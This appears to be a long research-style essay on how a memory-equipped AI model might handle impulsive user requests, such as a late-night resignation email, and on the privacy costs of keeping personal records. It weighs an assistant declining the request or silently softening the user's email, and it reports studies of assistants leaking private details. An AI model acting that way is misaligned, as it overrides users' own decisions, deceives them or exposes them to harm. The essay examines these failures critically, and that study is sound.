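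Another of their experiments compared impulsive and deliberate acts. Participants saw less of a man's true self in bad acts, such as smashing a car window, when he acted on impulse (6.11 out of 9) than when he acted deliberately (7.11). For good acts, such as giving his jacket to a homeless man, the ratings were almost identical (7.14 and 7.18). An assistant with this bias would question Dana's angry email but might let her give away a month's rent in a burst of sympathy, even if she would regret both in the morning.

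The researchers also tested whether beliefs about the true self cause such judgments by telling participants that a character was fundamentally good or evil. The effects were in the expected direction but small, especially for weakness of will. The bias is well supported, but this explanation of it is less certain.

These participants were people, but a language model learns from what people write and could easily have the same bias. Models simulating survey participants tend to choose the socially acceptable answer. A model biased against abrupt resignations may call Dana's an impulse and present that judgment as a fact about her. The same caution applies to Ruth. Confidence that her wish to leave is the authentic one may come partly from knowing that she ought to get away, rather than from evidence about her. The case for booking her train doesn't depend on where that confidence comes from,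 because it rests on the harm that delay could cause.

Developers could test a model with matched stories like those about the assassin. In one, Dana has calmly planned to stay on good terms with a colleague, and late at night she asks the assistant to send him a cruel message. In the other, she has calmly planned to send the cruel message, and late at night she asks the assistant to delete it. The requests are equally sudden, and she explains neither. If the model calls the first an impulse and the second a change of mind, it may be judging the requests by whether it approves of them.

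It may also be right, because people could well regret cruelty more often than kindness. Developers can find out only by comparing the model's forecasts with what users say once they are calm. For the same reason, developers should ask the model how likely Dana is to stand by her request on Thursday, rather than which request expresses her true self.

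## Showing users their past statements or adjusting silently

Dana's assistant predicts that she may well regret resigning, but it can't tell whether she has changed her mind since July. It still has to reply. It could send the email, hold it back or do something in between, with or without explaining why.

### Six replies to Dana

The table lists six possible replies. Each has one drawback if the forecast is right and Dana would disown the email once calm, and another if the forecast is wrong and she would stand by it.

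| Reply | Sample wording | If she would disown the email | If she would stand by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it | "Your email has gone to your manager." | She has resigned and may be unable to undo it. | No cost. |
| Ask one neutral question | "This will go to your manager straight away. Shall I send it now?" | She may say yes, and the email goes anyway. | A few seconds and perhaps some irritation. |
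| Show her July statement | "In July you said you wanted to stay until spring. Has that changed, or would you like to wait?" | She may send it anyway, perhaps sooner because the reminder annoyed her. | She has to answer for an old plan, and may drop a resignation she would have been glad of. |
| Offer a draft for the morning | "I can send this now or keep it as a draft until 9 tomorrow. Which would you like?" | Little if she accepts. If she refuses, the email goes. | A night's delay if she accepts, which could make her miss a deadline. |
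| Quietly soften the text | "Your email has gone to your manager." | She has still resigned, though more politely. | Her manager never reads what she meant to say, and she doesn't know. |
| Decline | "I'm not going to send this tonight." | Little, unless she sends it herself in a worse temper. | The assistant has blocked a decision that was hers to make. |

Dana would see the same message whether the assistant softened her email or sent it as she wrote it. Softening also helps only if she would regret the wording rather than the resignation itself. Even then, the assistant could help just as much by showing her a version without the second paragraph and asking which to send.

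A forecast too weak to justify a delay can still justify a question. On the scale used earlier, a regretted email does Dana 9 units of harm and an unwanted night's delay does 1, so a delay is worthwhile only if the chance of regret is above 10%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral question does 0.1 units of harm and stops three in ten of the emails she would regret. Asking then prevents an average of 2.7 units of harm for each email she would regret, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of regret is above about 4%.

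At the 54% forecast, asking reduces the expected loss by about 1.4, while holding the email overnight reduces it by about 4.4. If only expected loss mattered, the assistant should hold the email whatever Dana said. But the calculation leaves out her right to decide, which is the main reason to prefer a question or an offer.

### The case for showing the earlier statement

If the assistant shows Dana her July statement, she can check it against things only she knows. She may say that losing the promotion changed everything, that she never made the statement, or that she did but wants the email sent anyway. The assistant learns something its record didn't contain, and Dana still decides whether to send the email.

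Showing the user her past statements is most useful when the record is wrong. Suppose her brother borrowed her laptop in June and wrote that he wanted to hand in his notice before Christmas, and the assistant mistook the message for hers. If it said, "In June you told me you wanted to hand in your notice before Christmas," she would probably remember that her brother had used the laptop. If it silently counted the message as evidence of what she wanted and sent the email, she would have no chance to correct the mistake. She might still miss some errors when shown the record, since people can misremember which ideas were their own.

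The reminder should include Dana's reason if the record contains one. Lang suggests that a personalised advisor could remind people of past commitments together with the motives or beliefs behind them. If Dana wanted to stay until spring to collect a bonus in March, tonight's news doesn't affect that reason, and she may be glad of the reminder. If she wanted to stay because she expected the promotion, the reminder would show her that the reason no longer applies. Lang's co-reasoning advisor would also press users about gaps between their stated values and their behaviour, which Dana may be much less willing to discuss at midnight.

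The assistant can show past statements a little at a time. Fang and colleagues, who built the system for revisiting moments of laughter, let users uncover the context of each moment in layers. They note that too much detail can burden people, expose sensitive material or limit how they interpret a memory. For Dana, the assistant could show one dated sentence and open the full July conversation only if she asked.

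### The case against

Few people like having their own words quoted back to them in an argument. A user who reads "In July you said" may be uncomfortable to realize that the assistant has been keeping notes on them. Including the exact date and time would make the statement easier to check, but it would also make the reminder feel more like surveillance.

A reminder meant to slow Dana down could also make her send the email faster. Someone who feels that a machine is managing her can resist by insisting on what it is steering her away from.

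The opposite reaction would be harder to notice. Dana may keep to the July plan after she has stopped believing in it because she doesn't want to seem erratic, even to software. If she withdraws the email, a developer couldn't tell from her answer that night whether the reminder helped her remember what she wants or pressed her to be consistent. The developer could learn more by randomly giving some users a neutral question and others a dated quotation, then asking both groups a week later whether they were happy with their decisions.

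The assistant also has to choose what to quote. Dana's record includes her August remark that she couldn't stand another month in the job. If the assistant quotes only the July statement, it in effect argues for staying. Quoting both would be more balanced, much as Marchegiani's retriever would list a patient's statements on each side. But Dana made the August remark in anger, and reading it could anger her again.

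Ruth wants to leave her husband, who she says has hit her, and reminding her of her past statements could harm her. Telling her "You have often told me that your marriage is the centre of your life" would add guilt to her fear just as she was trying to get away. The assistant should book her train without bringing up what she has said before.

In less urgent cases, the assistant could ask before quoting. It might say, "You've talked to me about staying in this job before. Would it help to see what you said?" Dana would then know that the record exists and bears on her decision, and she could say no. If she accepts the offer of a draft, the assistant can wait to mention July until morning, when the reminder is less likely to provoke her.

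### The case for silent adjustment, and its main weakness

An assistant could instead adjust silently, using the record to shape its reply without telling Dana. It might write in shorter, calmer sentences, list "keep as a draft" above "send now", or have the draft open in the morning so that waiting takes no effort.

The assistant has to choose a tone and an order for the options in every reply, and it seems reasonable to choose them with Dana in mind. Explaining the choice could defeat its purpose, since saying "I'm keeping this short because you seem angry" is more provoking than simply keeping the reply short. Adjusting silently also avoids quoting her past statements back to her, which she may resent or feel pressured by.

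The main weakness of adjusting silently is that errors stay hidden, so nobody can correct them. Suppose a summary in Dana's record wrongly describes her as volatile. For months, the assistant lists "keep as a draft" first whenever she writes something blunt, even a complaint she has thought through calmly. She often picks the first option, so some of her letters go out late, and she never learns that the summary caused the delay.

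Some adjustments are much less risky than others, depending mainly on whether they can change what happens outside the conversation and whether Dana could notice them.

| Adjustment | What it can change | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Calmer tone and shorter sentences | How the reply feels | It need not mention this. |
| A draft open and ready in the morning | How easy it is to wait | It need not explain this, because Dana can see the draft. |
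| "Keep as a draft" listed first | Possibly which option she picks | Use the same order for everyone, or say why hers is different. |
| An extra confirmation step | When the email goes, and perhaps whether it goes | Tell her what in her record prompted it. |
| Softer wording in the email | What her manager reads | Show her both versions and let her choose. |
| No "send now" option | Whether the email goes tonight | Never do this silently. |

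Even the assistant's tone can do harm. The assistant may push Dana towards resigning if it soothes her by agreeing that her job is unbearable, or away from resigning if it sounds alarmed.

An assistant can also slow down some requests without using a personal record, for example by asking everyone to confirm before it sends a resignation email. This would involve no hidden judgment about Dana, and the company could publish the rule. When a mistaken email would do serious harm, what is known about people in general is already reason for caution, so using her record may add little except the risk of an unseen error.

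### How users want memory to shape replies

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer replies that draw on their own memories. Its 87 participants built memory profiles from their ChatGPT accounts and added recent events from their lives. They then compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one reply came from a model given nine relevant memories, and the other from the same model given none.

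The researchers also varied how strongly they encouraged the model to use the memories. They instructed it to use memories only where they would meaningfully improve the answer (conservative), wherever they were relevant and appropriate (ordinary), or whenever possible (aggressive).

| Participants' choice | Conservative instruction | Ordinary instruction | Aggressive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
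| Reply with memory | 43.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Reply without memory | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.3% |
| About the same | 16.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% |

Memory gave no clear advantage, and participants liked it least when the model used it most readily. The results also depended on the model. With the ordinary instruction, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. These figures may not apply to everyday use, because the researchers selected pairs in which memory had substantially changed the reply.

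When participants had a clear preference, they tended to favour replies that used memories if the memories were relevant to the question and supported the reply's assumptions about the user. Unwarranted assumptions counted against a reply. By this standard, "In July you said you wanted to stay until spring" should be more acceptable than "I know you don't really want to leave."

Automatic judges chose replies that used memory much more often than people did. In the comparisons where participants had a clear preference, they chose the reply with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67.2% of the time. A reward model, which scores replies and can guide another model's training, chose it 81.1% of the time when it could see the memories. Training an assistant with such judges could teach it to bring up users' pasts more often than they would like.

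The researchers then trained their own model to predict which reply each participant would choose. It was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the reply without memory. On the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident, it was right 88.8% of the time. An assistant could use such a model to leave memories out unless the user would probably welcome them. But the researchers warn against treating a predicted preference as consent. Dana might like a reply that draws on her July statement even if she never agreed to let the assistant keep it.

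The study looked at single replies to participants' own past questions, and the researchers told participants to leave out sensitive information. It didn't test angry requests or compare using a memory openly with using it silently. Participants' preferences were also somewhat unstable. When ten of them repeated some of their judgments three days later, they favoured the same reply in 68% of comparisons.

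### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, aims to "maximize users' autonomy" and ranks instructions by authority. The lowest-ranked are guidelines, such as avoiding swearing, which a model can set aside based on a user's history alone. A user's explicit request ranks higher, and a later request overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it. Dana's record could therefore reasonably affect the assistant's tone, but her July statement doesn't cancel tonight's instruction.

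The *Model Spec* also asks for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. This supports checking with Dana before sending a resignation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a related principle that agents should prefer reversible approaches and disclose irreversible actions.

The notes also cover guidance on distress, added in October 2025, under which a model should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. For Dana, this might mean recognising that losing the promotion hurt without agreeing that her manager is a snake. OpenAI's summary of a later *Model Spec* update, in August 2026, covers teenagers, false premises and models' limits, among other topics, but mentions no change to the rules on autonomy or irreversible actions.

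*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's models to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. By analogy, Claude could tell Dana it was worried about the email, then send it if she insisted.

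The constitution also asks Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", but without being paternalistic or dishonest. Secretly softening Dana's email would presumably be both. Askell and colleagues also consider excessive caution a real risk, so declining to send the email isn't automatically the safe choice.

Long-term flourishing is closer to Dana's interests than to her calm-state preference. These passages give an assistant reasons to care about both her welfare and her choices, but no method for weighing what she wants tonight against what she would want once calm.

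### Advance consent and self-binding directives

Dana could settle that question herself by telling the assistant, on a calm day, what to do the next time she wants to resign in anger. Her advance consent would give the assistant permission, which it can't get from a forecast.

Psychiatry has a stronger version, the self-binding directive. Someone who refuses medication whenever a manic episode begins might agree, while well, that doctors should treat them next time despite their refusal. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a patient can write an ordinary psychiatric advance directive alone, but writes a self-binding one with the treatment team, and a team representative also signs it. The patient can't revoke it during the kind of crisis it covers. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives, but German law does not.

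Many people who might use a self-binding directive support the idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The survey asked about a statement that a person's care plan should stand even if they no longer agree with it when ill. Of the respondents, 77% thought this was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% opposed it.

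Gergel and colleagues also analysed written reasons from 565 of these people. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions. Fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as ensuring treatment or reducing risk. One person who already had such an arrangement said it "gives back the power to me".

The true level of support may be lower. The survey went to 20,134 people on a charity's mailing list, and only about 5.6% completed it, including carers who filled in a separate version. The question opened with the claim that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. It also didn't mention involuntary treatment, so some supporters may have been thinking of something milder.

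Of the 65 people who rejected the idea and explained why, about half had practical concerns, such as changing their mind and forgetting to update the plan. Two in five said their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell. One described being happy and productive when manic and making important progress in life. Two in five objected that overruling them would violate their rights or dignity, and one of them wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human."

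The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also rejects involuntary treatment, although it supports advance planning. Other critics worry mainly that doctors might enforce a directive before the patient has lost the capacity to decide. Few respondents raised this problem, and most seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only once illness had clearly impaired their ability to decide.

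That assumption makes a self-binding directive a poor model for ordinary anger. Dana can be furious and still understand what it means to resign, so a rule that she couldn't revoke would go too far. A milder one might say:

> If I ask you to send a resignation email after 10 at night, keep it as a draft until 9 the next morning. If I tell you to send it anyway, wait ten minutes, ask me once more, then do what I say. Ask me in April whether I still want this rule.

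The rule depends on the hour and the type of email, so the assistant doesn't have to guess Dana's mood. She can always override it, which protects her if she has a midnight deadline or changes her mind. The April review reduces the risk that the rule will stay in place after she stops wanting it.

Dana might want a firmer rule for nights when she has been drinking, because severe intoxication can impair her ability to make decisions much more than anger usually does. But a psychiatric team can assess a patient before enforcing a directive, while the assistant could judge how drunk Dana was only from her typing.

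Advance consent may also reflect someone else's wishes. A few of the survey's respondents feared undue influence from relatives, clinicians or others, and one opponent described their family as very controlling. Ruth's husband could pressure her to set a rule that delays any message to her sister, or set it himself while using her account. Even a ten-minute wait could be dangerous. The assistant should ignore such a rule whenever a request suggests that the user is trying to get away from someone who might hurt them.

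## The privacy cost of keeping the record

To predict whether Dana will stand by an angry email, an assistant needs examples of what she has asked for in anger and what she thought of it afterwards. The useful entries cover her outbursts, nights she had been drinking, quarrels at home and panic attacks, along with the assistant's guesses about her mood. Few people would want anyone to read such a file, and some of the guesses will be wrong.

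The file also describes people who never agreed to be in it. Dana's might cover her manager, her colleague Priya and the brother who borrowed her laptop.

### Who might see the record

The company that runs the assistant holds the record and may use it for other purposes. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists targeted advertising, model training and sale to third parties among the possibilities. A court could order the company to keep the record or hand it over. If Dana used a work account, her employer might be able to read it. An intruder with her password could read about her worst evenings going back years.

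Someone with access to Ruth's phone could do the most harm. If her husband picked it up unlocked, a single line showing that she had asked about trains to her sister's could put her in danger.

Jarin and colleagues tested how much sensitive material assistants keep. In June and July 2026, they posed as two invented users in conversations with five assistants. Between them, the users revealed 83 kinds of personal detail, including illnesses, drinking and self-harm. In the first set of conversations, the users never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the second, they pasted in text that happened to contain a phrase such as "remember this", as a forwarded email might. The table shows how much four of the assistants stored, and how often they still revealed a detail when asked directly after the researchers had deleted everything.

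| Assistant | Details stored, no cue | Details stored, cue in pasted text | Leakage rate after full deletion (no cue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 84.3% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 65.1% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 47.0% | 0.6% |

After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed a bowel disease, experiences of harassment and drug use. The fifth assistant, the companion app Replika, had a leakage rate of about 69% on mental health. Gemini did well on direct questions, but indirect prompts still drew out some details.

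The assistants' memory pages were also incomplete. On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the pages did. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details at the time, though Gemini has since added its Memory summary. Jarin and colleagues used only two invented people and couldn't see inside the systems, so they can't say where the deleted details survived. But Ruth would be unwise to assume that clearing the assistant's memory had made her phone safe.

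The assistant itself can also send the record to someone. In a proof-of-concept test, Gemini put 59 of the 83 details, including heavy drinking with blackouts, into emails to an outside recipient at least once, although the conversations hadn't mentioned them.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why such an email would be wrong even if Dana had willingly told the assistant about her drinking. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Dana may expect her doctor to tell a nurse how much she drinks, but not to tell her manager, since the same information would then go to a different recipient for a different purpose.

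The theory also raises a question about forecasting itself. Suppose Dana asks whether it's safe to take a painkiller and mentions that she has had a bottle of wine. If the assistant later uses this to decide that her late-night emails need a second look, nobody else has learned anything, but the assistant has used what she said in a health question to judge her reliability. She may well think this breaks the terms on which she shared the information.

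In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) turned the theory into a test. They wrote profiles of 10 imaginary people, averaging 147 personal details each, about matters such as health, money, relationships and legal trouble. They paired each profile with about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan or negotiating a lease with a landlord. For each task, the model received all of the person's details as memories and had to write the message.

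The researchers asked GPT-5 to judge which details belonged in which message from the perspective of three kinds of person: one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They repeated the request ten times for each and scored only the pairings of detail and message on which every judgment agreed. An average task had about seven necessary details and 84 that should be left out of the message.

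Each model attempted each task five times. The violation score is the share of details that the model revealed at least once in a task where they didn't belong. Completeness is the share of necessary details that it included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
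| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In some of the stranger lapses, models told an emergency room about a withheld bonus, gave a company's HR department the case number of a divorce, and told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. The models often picked the right subject but failed to separate the details the recipient needed from the rest. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial details it needed and 14% of those it didn't.

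The violation score is harsh because it counts one slip as much as many. If a model has a probability $p$ of revealing a detail in one attempt, its probability of revealing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A 5% risk becomes 23% after five attempts. GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of details after one attempt at one task, but 9.6% after one attempt at each of 40 tasks. This seems a fair way to count, because real users also give a model more tasks over time.

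When Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the necessary details constant and added more details that didn't belong, GPT-5's violations rose steadily and its completeness stayed the same. A record of Dana's angry evenings would be this kind of addition for most of what she asks her assistant to write. It wouldn't improve her loan application, and it would add private details that the model could disclose.

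Telling GPT-5 to include only what was strictly required reduced violations, but its messages also left out more of what the recipient needed. In a test on Qwen-3, letting the model reason before it answered reduced violations with little effect on completeness.

### Newer models on the same test

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) ran CIMemories on later models and reported violation rates of 2.6% for GPT-5.5 and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 25.1%, because the original judgments about which details belonged where weren't public. Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 produce new ones, so GPT-5.5 was scored against its own judgments.

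Some of those opinions are debatable. GPT-5.5 judged that an employee explaining a change in productivity to a performance review committee needed to mention having missed no days since becoming sober. If Dana's assistant made the same judgment, it could tell her employer about her drinking and still get a perfect score.

Tamber and colleagues also collected their own scenarios, with judgments from 599 people. In one, a manager asked for a message giving only the general reason for an employee's absence. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the employee was in a safehouse under police protection. Models have probably improved since 2025, but even one disclosure like this can cause harm.

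Training can make a model better or worse at keeping private details out of settings where they don't belong. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may bring up private memories inappropriately, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had wrongly revealed about 26% of details after 48 tasks, while a version trained to share only what suits the setting stayed below 5%.

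CIMemories has other limits. Its people are invented, each task takes a single message, and the model sees every memory, whereas a commercial assistant would usually retrieve only some. It also counts a detail as revealed only if the message states it in full. Saying that Dana "had a difficult autumn" wouldn't count, though her manager might understand the hint.

### Why deletion is hard

Dana might decide she no longer wants the assistant to know about the wine. If she deletes the message where she mentioned it, the record may still contain the assistant's reply advising her to wait until she is sober, and another from the next day suggesting a quieter weekend. A reader could work out what she said from these replies, even if neither mentions wine.

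*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a model that they live in Paris. Even after deleting that message and the model's acknowledgement, anyone could infer the city from two later replies. Letting old messages drop out of the prompt doesn't prevent this either, because a newer reply may repeat information from an older one.

Current products don't handle deletion well. Ohrimenko found that ChatGPT users can't delete one message without deleting the whole conversation. Copilot lets users remove a saved fact, but the assistant can still find it in the old chat. Gemini lets users delete a single prompt, but the replies that depended on it remain.

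Her definition of deletion is strict. The system must delete the message, every reply the model wrote with that message in its prompt, every reply written with one of those replies in its prompt, and so on. Formally, if $m$ is the message and $m'$ is any reply that had it in the prompt, the set to delete is

$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m'} \text{Dep}(m')$$

In an ordinary chat, the model writes each reply with all the earlier messages in the prompt, so deleting the first message would mean deleting nearly everything. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages and recording which messages were used for each reply.

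In one experiment, users told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, facts about themselves and then asked it to forget one. An ordinary version with memory still answered 96% of questions about the forgotten fact. With DeLLM, the model answered 2.5%, close to the 1% for a model that had never been told the fact, and it still answered every question about the other facts. Another method deleted messages that resembled the request. To forget as thoroughly as DeLLM, it had to delete so much that the model could answer only 26% of questions about the facts it was supposed to keep.

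DeLLM still misses connections between the user's own messages. If someone deletes "I live in Paris" but once said they usually run beside the Seine, the city is easy to guess. Giving the model fewer messages lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 84% to 79% on one set of conversations, but raised it from 68% to 89% on a larger set with longer messages. Ohrimenko's definition also allows a system to hide a message from the model without destroying it. This would keep the message out of replies, but a court could still obtain it.

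A forecast can also preserve deleted information. After Dana's assistant counted her four angry requests, with the old ones at half weight, its totals were 7 for requests she disowned and 6 for requests she stood by. If she deletes the chat about the one she disowned, the disowned count should fall from 7 to 6, and the forecast chance that she will disown a request should fall from 54% to 50%. If the assistant keeps the old count, anyone who knows that it started at 6 can tell that she once regretted a request.

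### Legal duties and a court order

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (2016), defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this can include opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on an exam script. So a stored guess that Dana was furious on 6 October would presumably be her personal data, even if the guess was wrong.

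Article 9 bars companies from processing data about physical and mental health, sex life, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the Court held that this rule also covers information that reveals such facts indirectly, in a case where publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, an inference from Dana's messages that she is depressed or dependent on alcohol would probably count as health data, though an inference that she was angry one evening probably wouldn't.

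Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their data, and Article 17 gives them a right to have it erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply both rights to assistants' memories. Companies would have to show users everything about them that can influence the assistant, and a deleted fact could no longer affect what it says or does. By that standard, a memory page that omits a fifth of the record doesn't give proper access.

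The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for legal claims, and courts elsewhere can order companies to keep data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. The order was part of a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and others, which had nothing to do with most of those users. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. An angry conversation that a user deleted in June 2025 may therefore have been kept, even though the user had good reason to think it was gone.

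### Is the record worth its cost?

In the earlier calculations, using Dana's record helped only a little. Taking her four angry requests into account changed the decision only when she could withdraw a resignation and a delay was harmful. Even then, it reduced the expected loss by just 0.06 units, where one unit is the harm of a resignation she regrets but can withdraw.

Suppose she faces two such decisions each year, so the record saves her 0.12 units a year. If her employer reading the record would do her 100 units of harm, it isn't worth keeping once the yearly chance of that happening exceeds about 1 in 800. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the benefit or the harm. But even a small risk matters, because one leak would do much more harm than one better forecast would do good.

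If Dana had calmly stood by a nearly identical email in the past, that one precedent would lower the forecast of regret from 60% to about 23%. In the case where delay is harmful, sending the email rather than holding it would then reduce her loss by about 0.8 units, more than ten times the reduction from using the four episodes. If she had disowned the earlier email, her verdict would not have changed the decision, because the assistant would have paused anyway. Rich profiles add little to forecasts by comparison, so a few sentences of the record may provide most of the benefit while the rest creates most of the risk.

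### The smallest useful record

For Dana's job, the record might contain only two entries:

> In July 2026, when I was calm, I said I wanted to stay in this job until spring. I haven't confirmed that since I lost the promotion. On 8 October 2026, when I was calm, I confirmed that I was glad I hadn't sent the resignation email on the 6th. Ask me again in April.

These entries leave out the manager, Priya, the wine and the sleepless week. Dana has seen both entries, so she could correct them, and they contain no guesses about her personality. Someone who read them would still learn that she had considered resigning, which she might not want her employer to know. The rule she could set in advance, to hold resignation emails until 9 a.m., would reveal even less and need no history.

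Such a short record leaves out the original conversation, so nobody can check whether Dana said in July that she wanted to stay or only agreed when the assistant suggested it. She can confirm an entry only if she is willing to revisit an unpleasant evening. The record also can't show a worsening pattern that might mean she is in danger, so any notes kept for that purpose would need their own limits and justification.

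Each entry also has to make sense on its own. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that many memories in CIMemories depend on earlier ones, so separating them can make it unclear who "he" is. Similarly, "Glad I didn't send it" would be useless without the email it refers to, and could mislead if matched to the wrong one.

### Selection, expiry, local storage and consent

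RUMS is one way to decide which memories are worth using. It picks them by how much they reduce a model's uncertainty. It samples several replies and measures the model's uncertainty about each next word. Fisher and colleagues let it choose up to five of 50 facts about a user, such as age or location. Because RUMS is slow, they trained a small model to imitate its choices.

This limits what the main model receives, and so what it can leak in a reply. The company still has to store all 50 facts, because the system needs them to choose five. A company could improve privacy further with a related test, checking which kinds of entry had ever changed a decision about pausing among users who agreed to take part. It could then stop storing the rest.

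Letting memories expire reduces how much can leak. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose in *FSFM* that memories fade unless the user returns to them, following the curve $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the time since the last use and $\lambda$ sets the speed. If memories lost half their strength every 30 days, Dana's July statement would have an eighth of its strength left by 6 October, when the assistant needed it. Slower fading would preserve more of that statement, but it would also preserve her outbursts for longer.

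Gu and colleagues list emotional intensity as one factor in how long a memory lasts. If stronger feelings made memories last longer, as they often do in people, the assistant would keep Dana's fury and forget her calm plans, which is the reverse of what this task needs. Their tests used business data from China Mobile, where they work. The system removed all the content they classed as dangerous but was guaranteed to keep only "more than 70%" of the valuable content, so an automatic rule could also remove the few entries that matter. A fixed review date, when Dana renews an entry or lets it expire, would be safer. The system would also have to delete any summaries that drew on the expired entry.

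Storing sensitive entries on the user's device would keep them from the company and make them harder for a court to obtain from it. Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping the most sensitive memories local and sending only a disguised version elsewhere. Dana's phone could do the arithmetic and send the assistant only an instruction to offer a draft. But if the phone sends the entries to a large model for interpretation, much of the protection is lost. A model small enough to run on the phone may protect privacy less well. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, a small model specially trained to protect privacy still had a violation rate of 25.4% on CIMemories, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.5. Local storage also doesn't protect Ruth if her husband has the phone.

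Jarin and colleagues also recommend matching the consent request to how sensitive an entry is, with a password or PIN for the riskiest kinds. For this task, the assistant should ask separately for permission to store emotional episodes and to use them in forecasts. Dana might accept a reminder of what she said about a bad night but not want it to affect how the assistant treats her next email. The assistant should ask on a calm day, because someone who is drunk or distraught may agree just to dismiss the question.

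Consent is weakest when the user isn't free to refuse. Ruth's husband could insist that she turn memory on so he can read it later, and a PIN won't protect her if he can make her type it. For someone in her position, an assistant that keeps nothing would be safer than one that keeps a short, carefully confirmed record.

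## When the record holds users to their past selves

Even if nobody else ever reads a personal record, an assistant that relies on it may make it harder for the user to change.

Suppose Leah has spent two years asking her assistant to soften her emails. She apologises before asking for anything, and she has twice regretted sending something sharp. Her record includes the line "avoids conflict and regrets being blunt". Then she decides to become more assertive but doesn't tell the assistant. She starts by calmly writing to a colleague who keeps asking her to cover his shifts, "No, I can't do Saturday. Please stop asking me."

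### The feedback loop

The assistant can turn this message into further evidence about the old Leah in four steps:

1. It predicts from the past. Leah has only ever been this blunt when angry, so the assistant forecasts that she will regret the message.
2. It shapes its reply to fit. It offers a draft that begins "I'm so sorry" and suggests that she might manage the following Saturday.
3. Leah acts within that reply. She is tired, the draft is ready, and she wonders whether she was rude. She sends it.
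4. The assistant stores the result as confirmation. Her record now contains another blunt message that she apparently thought better of.

The next time she is firm, the assistant will be more confident that she has lost her temper.

A survey of agent memory, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), describes personalisation as a loop in which each interaction updates the assistant's model of the user, which steers what the assistant does next. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, compare this with social media, where what people see affects what they choose next. A repeated choice may therefore reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. They offer the comparison as a hypothesis and don't claim to have shown that assistants influence users' choices in this way.

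Some designs make the loop more likely. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) presents a system that keeps a stable profile of each user, partly because personality and communication style tend to stay consistent over time. This assumption is reasonable for most people, but Leah is trying to change the trait her profile describes.

The harm the loop does depends on what the assistant counts as a verdict. Suppose it starts with a 60% forecast that Leah will regret a firm message, and gives that forecast the weight of ten cases. She then writes 20 firm messages, all of which she would stand by when calm. If the assistant counts her calm verdicts, its forecast falls to 6/30, or 20%. If it instead counts each softer draft she accepts as regret, and she accepts half of them, its forecast falls only to 16/30, or 53%. After 100 messages, the two forecasts are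 5% and 51%. As she writes more, the second forecast approaches the rate at which she accepts the assistant's own drafts.

### When history overrides a new decision

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested whether models resist a user who changes direction. In each test, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing with a model whether removing an employee named Alex had been right. The executive then asked for an email or announcement that went against the position the conversation had reached, such as an offer to reinstate Alex.

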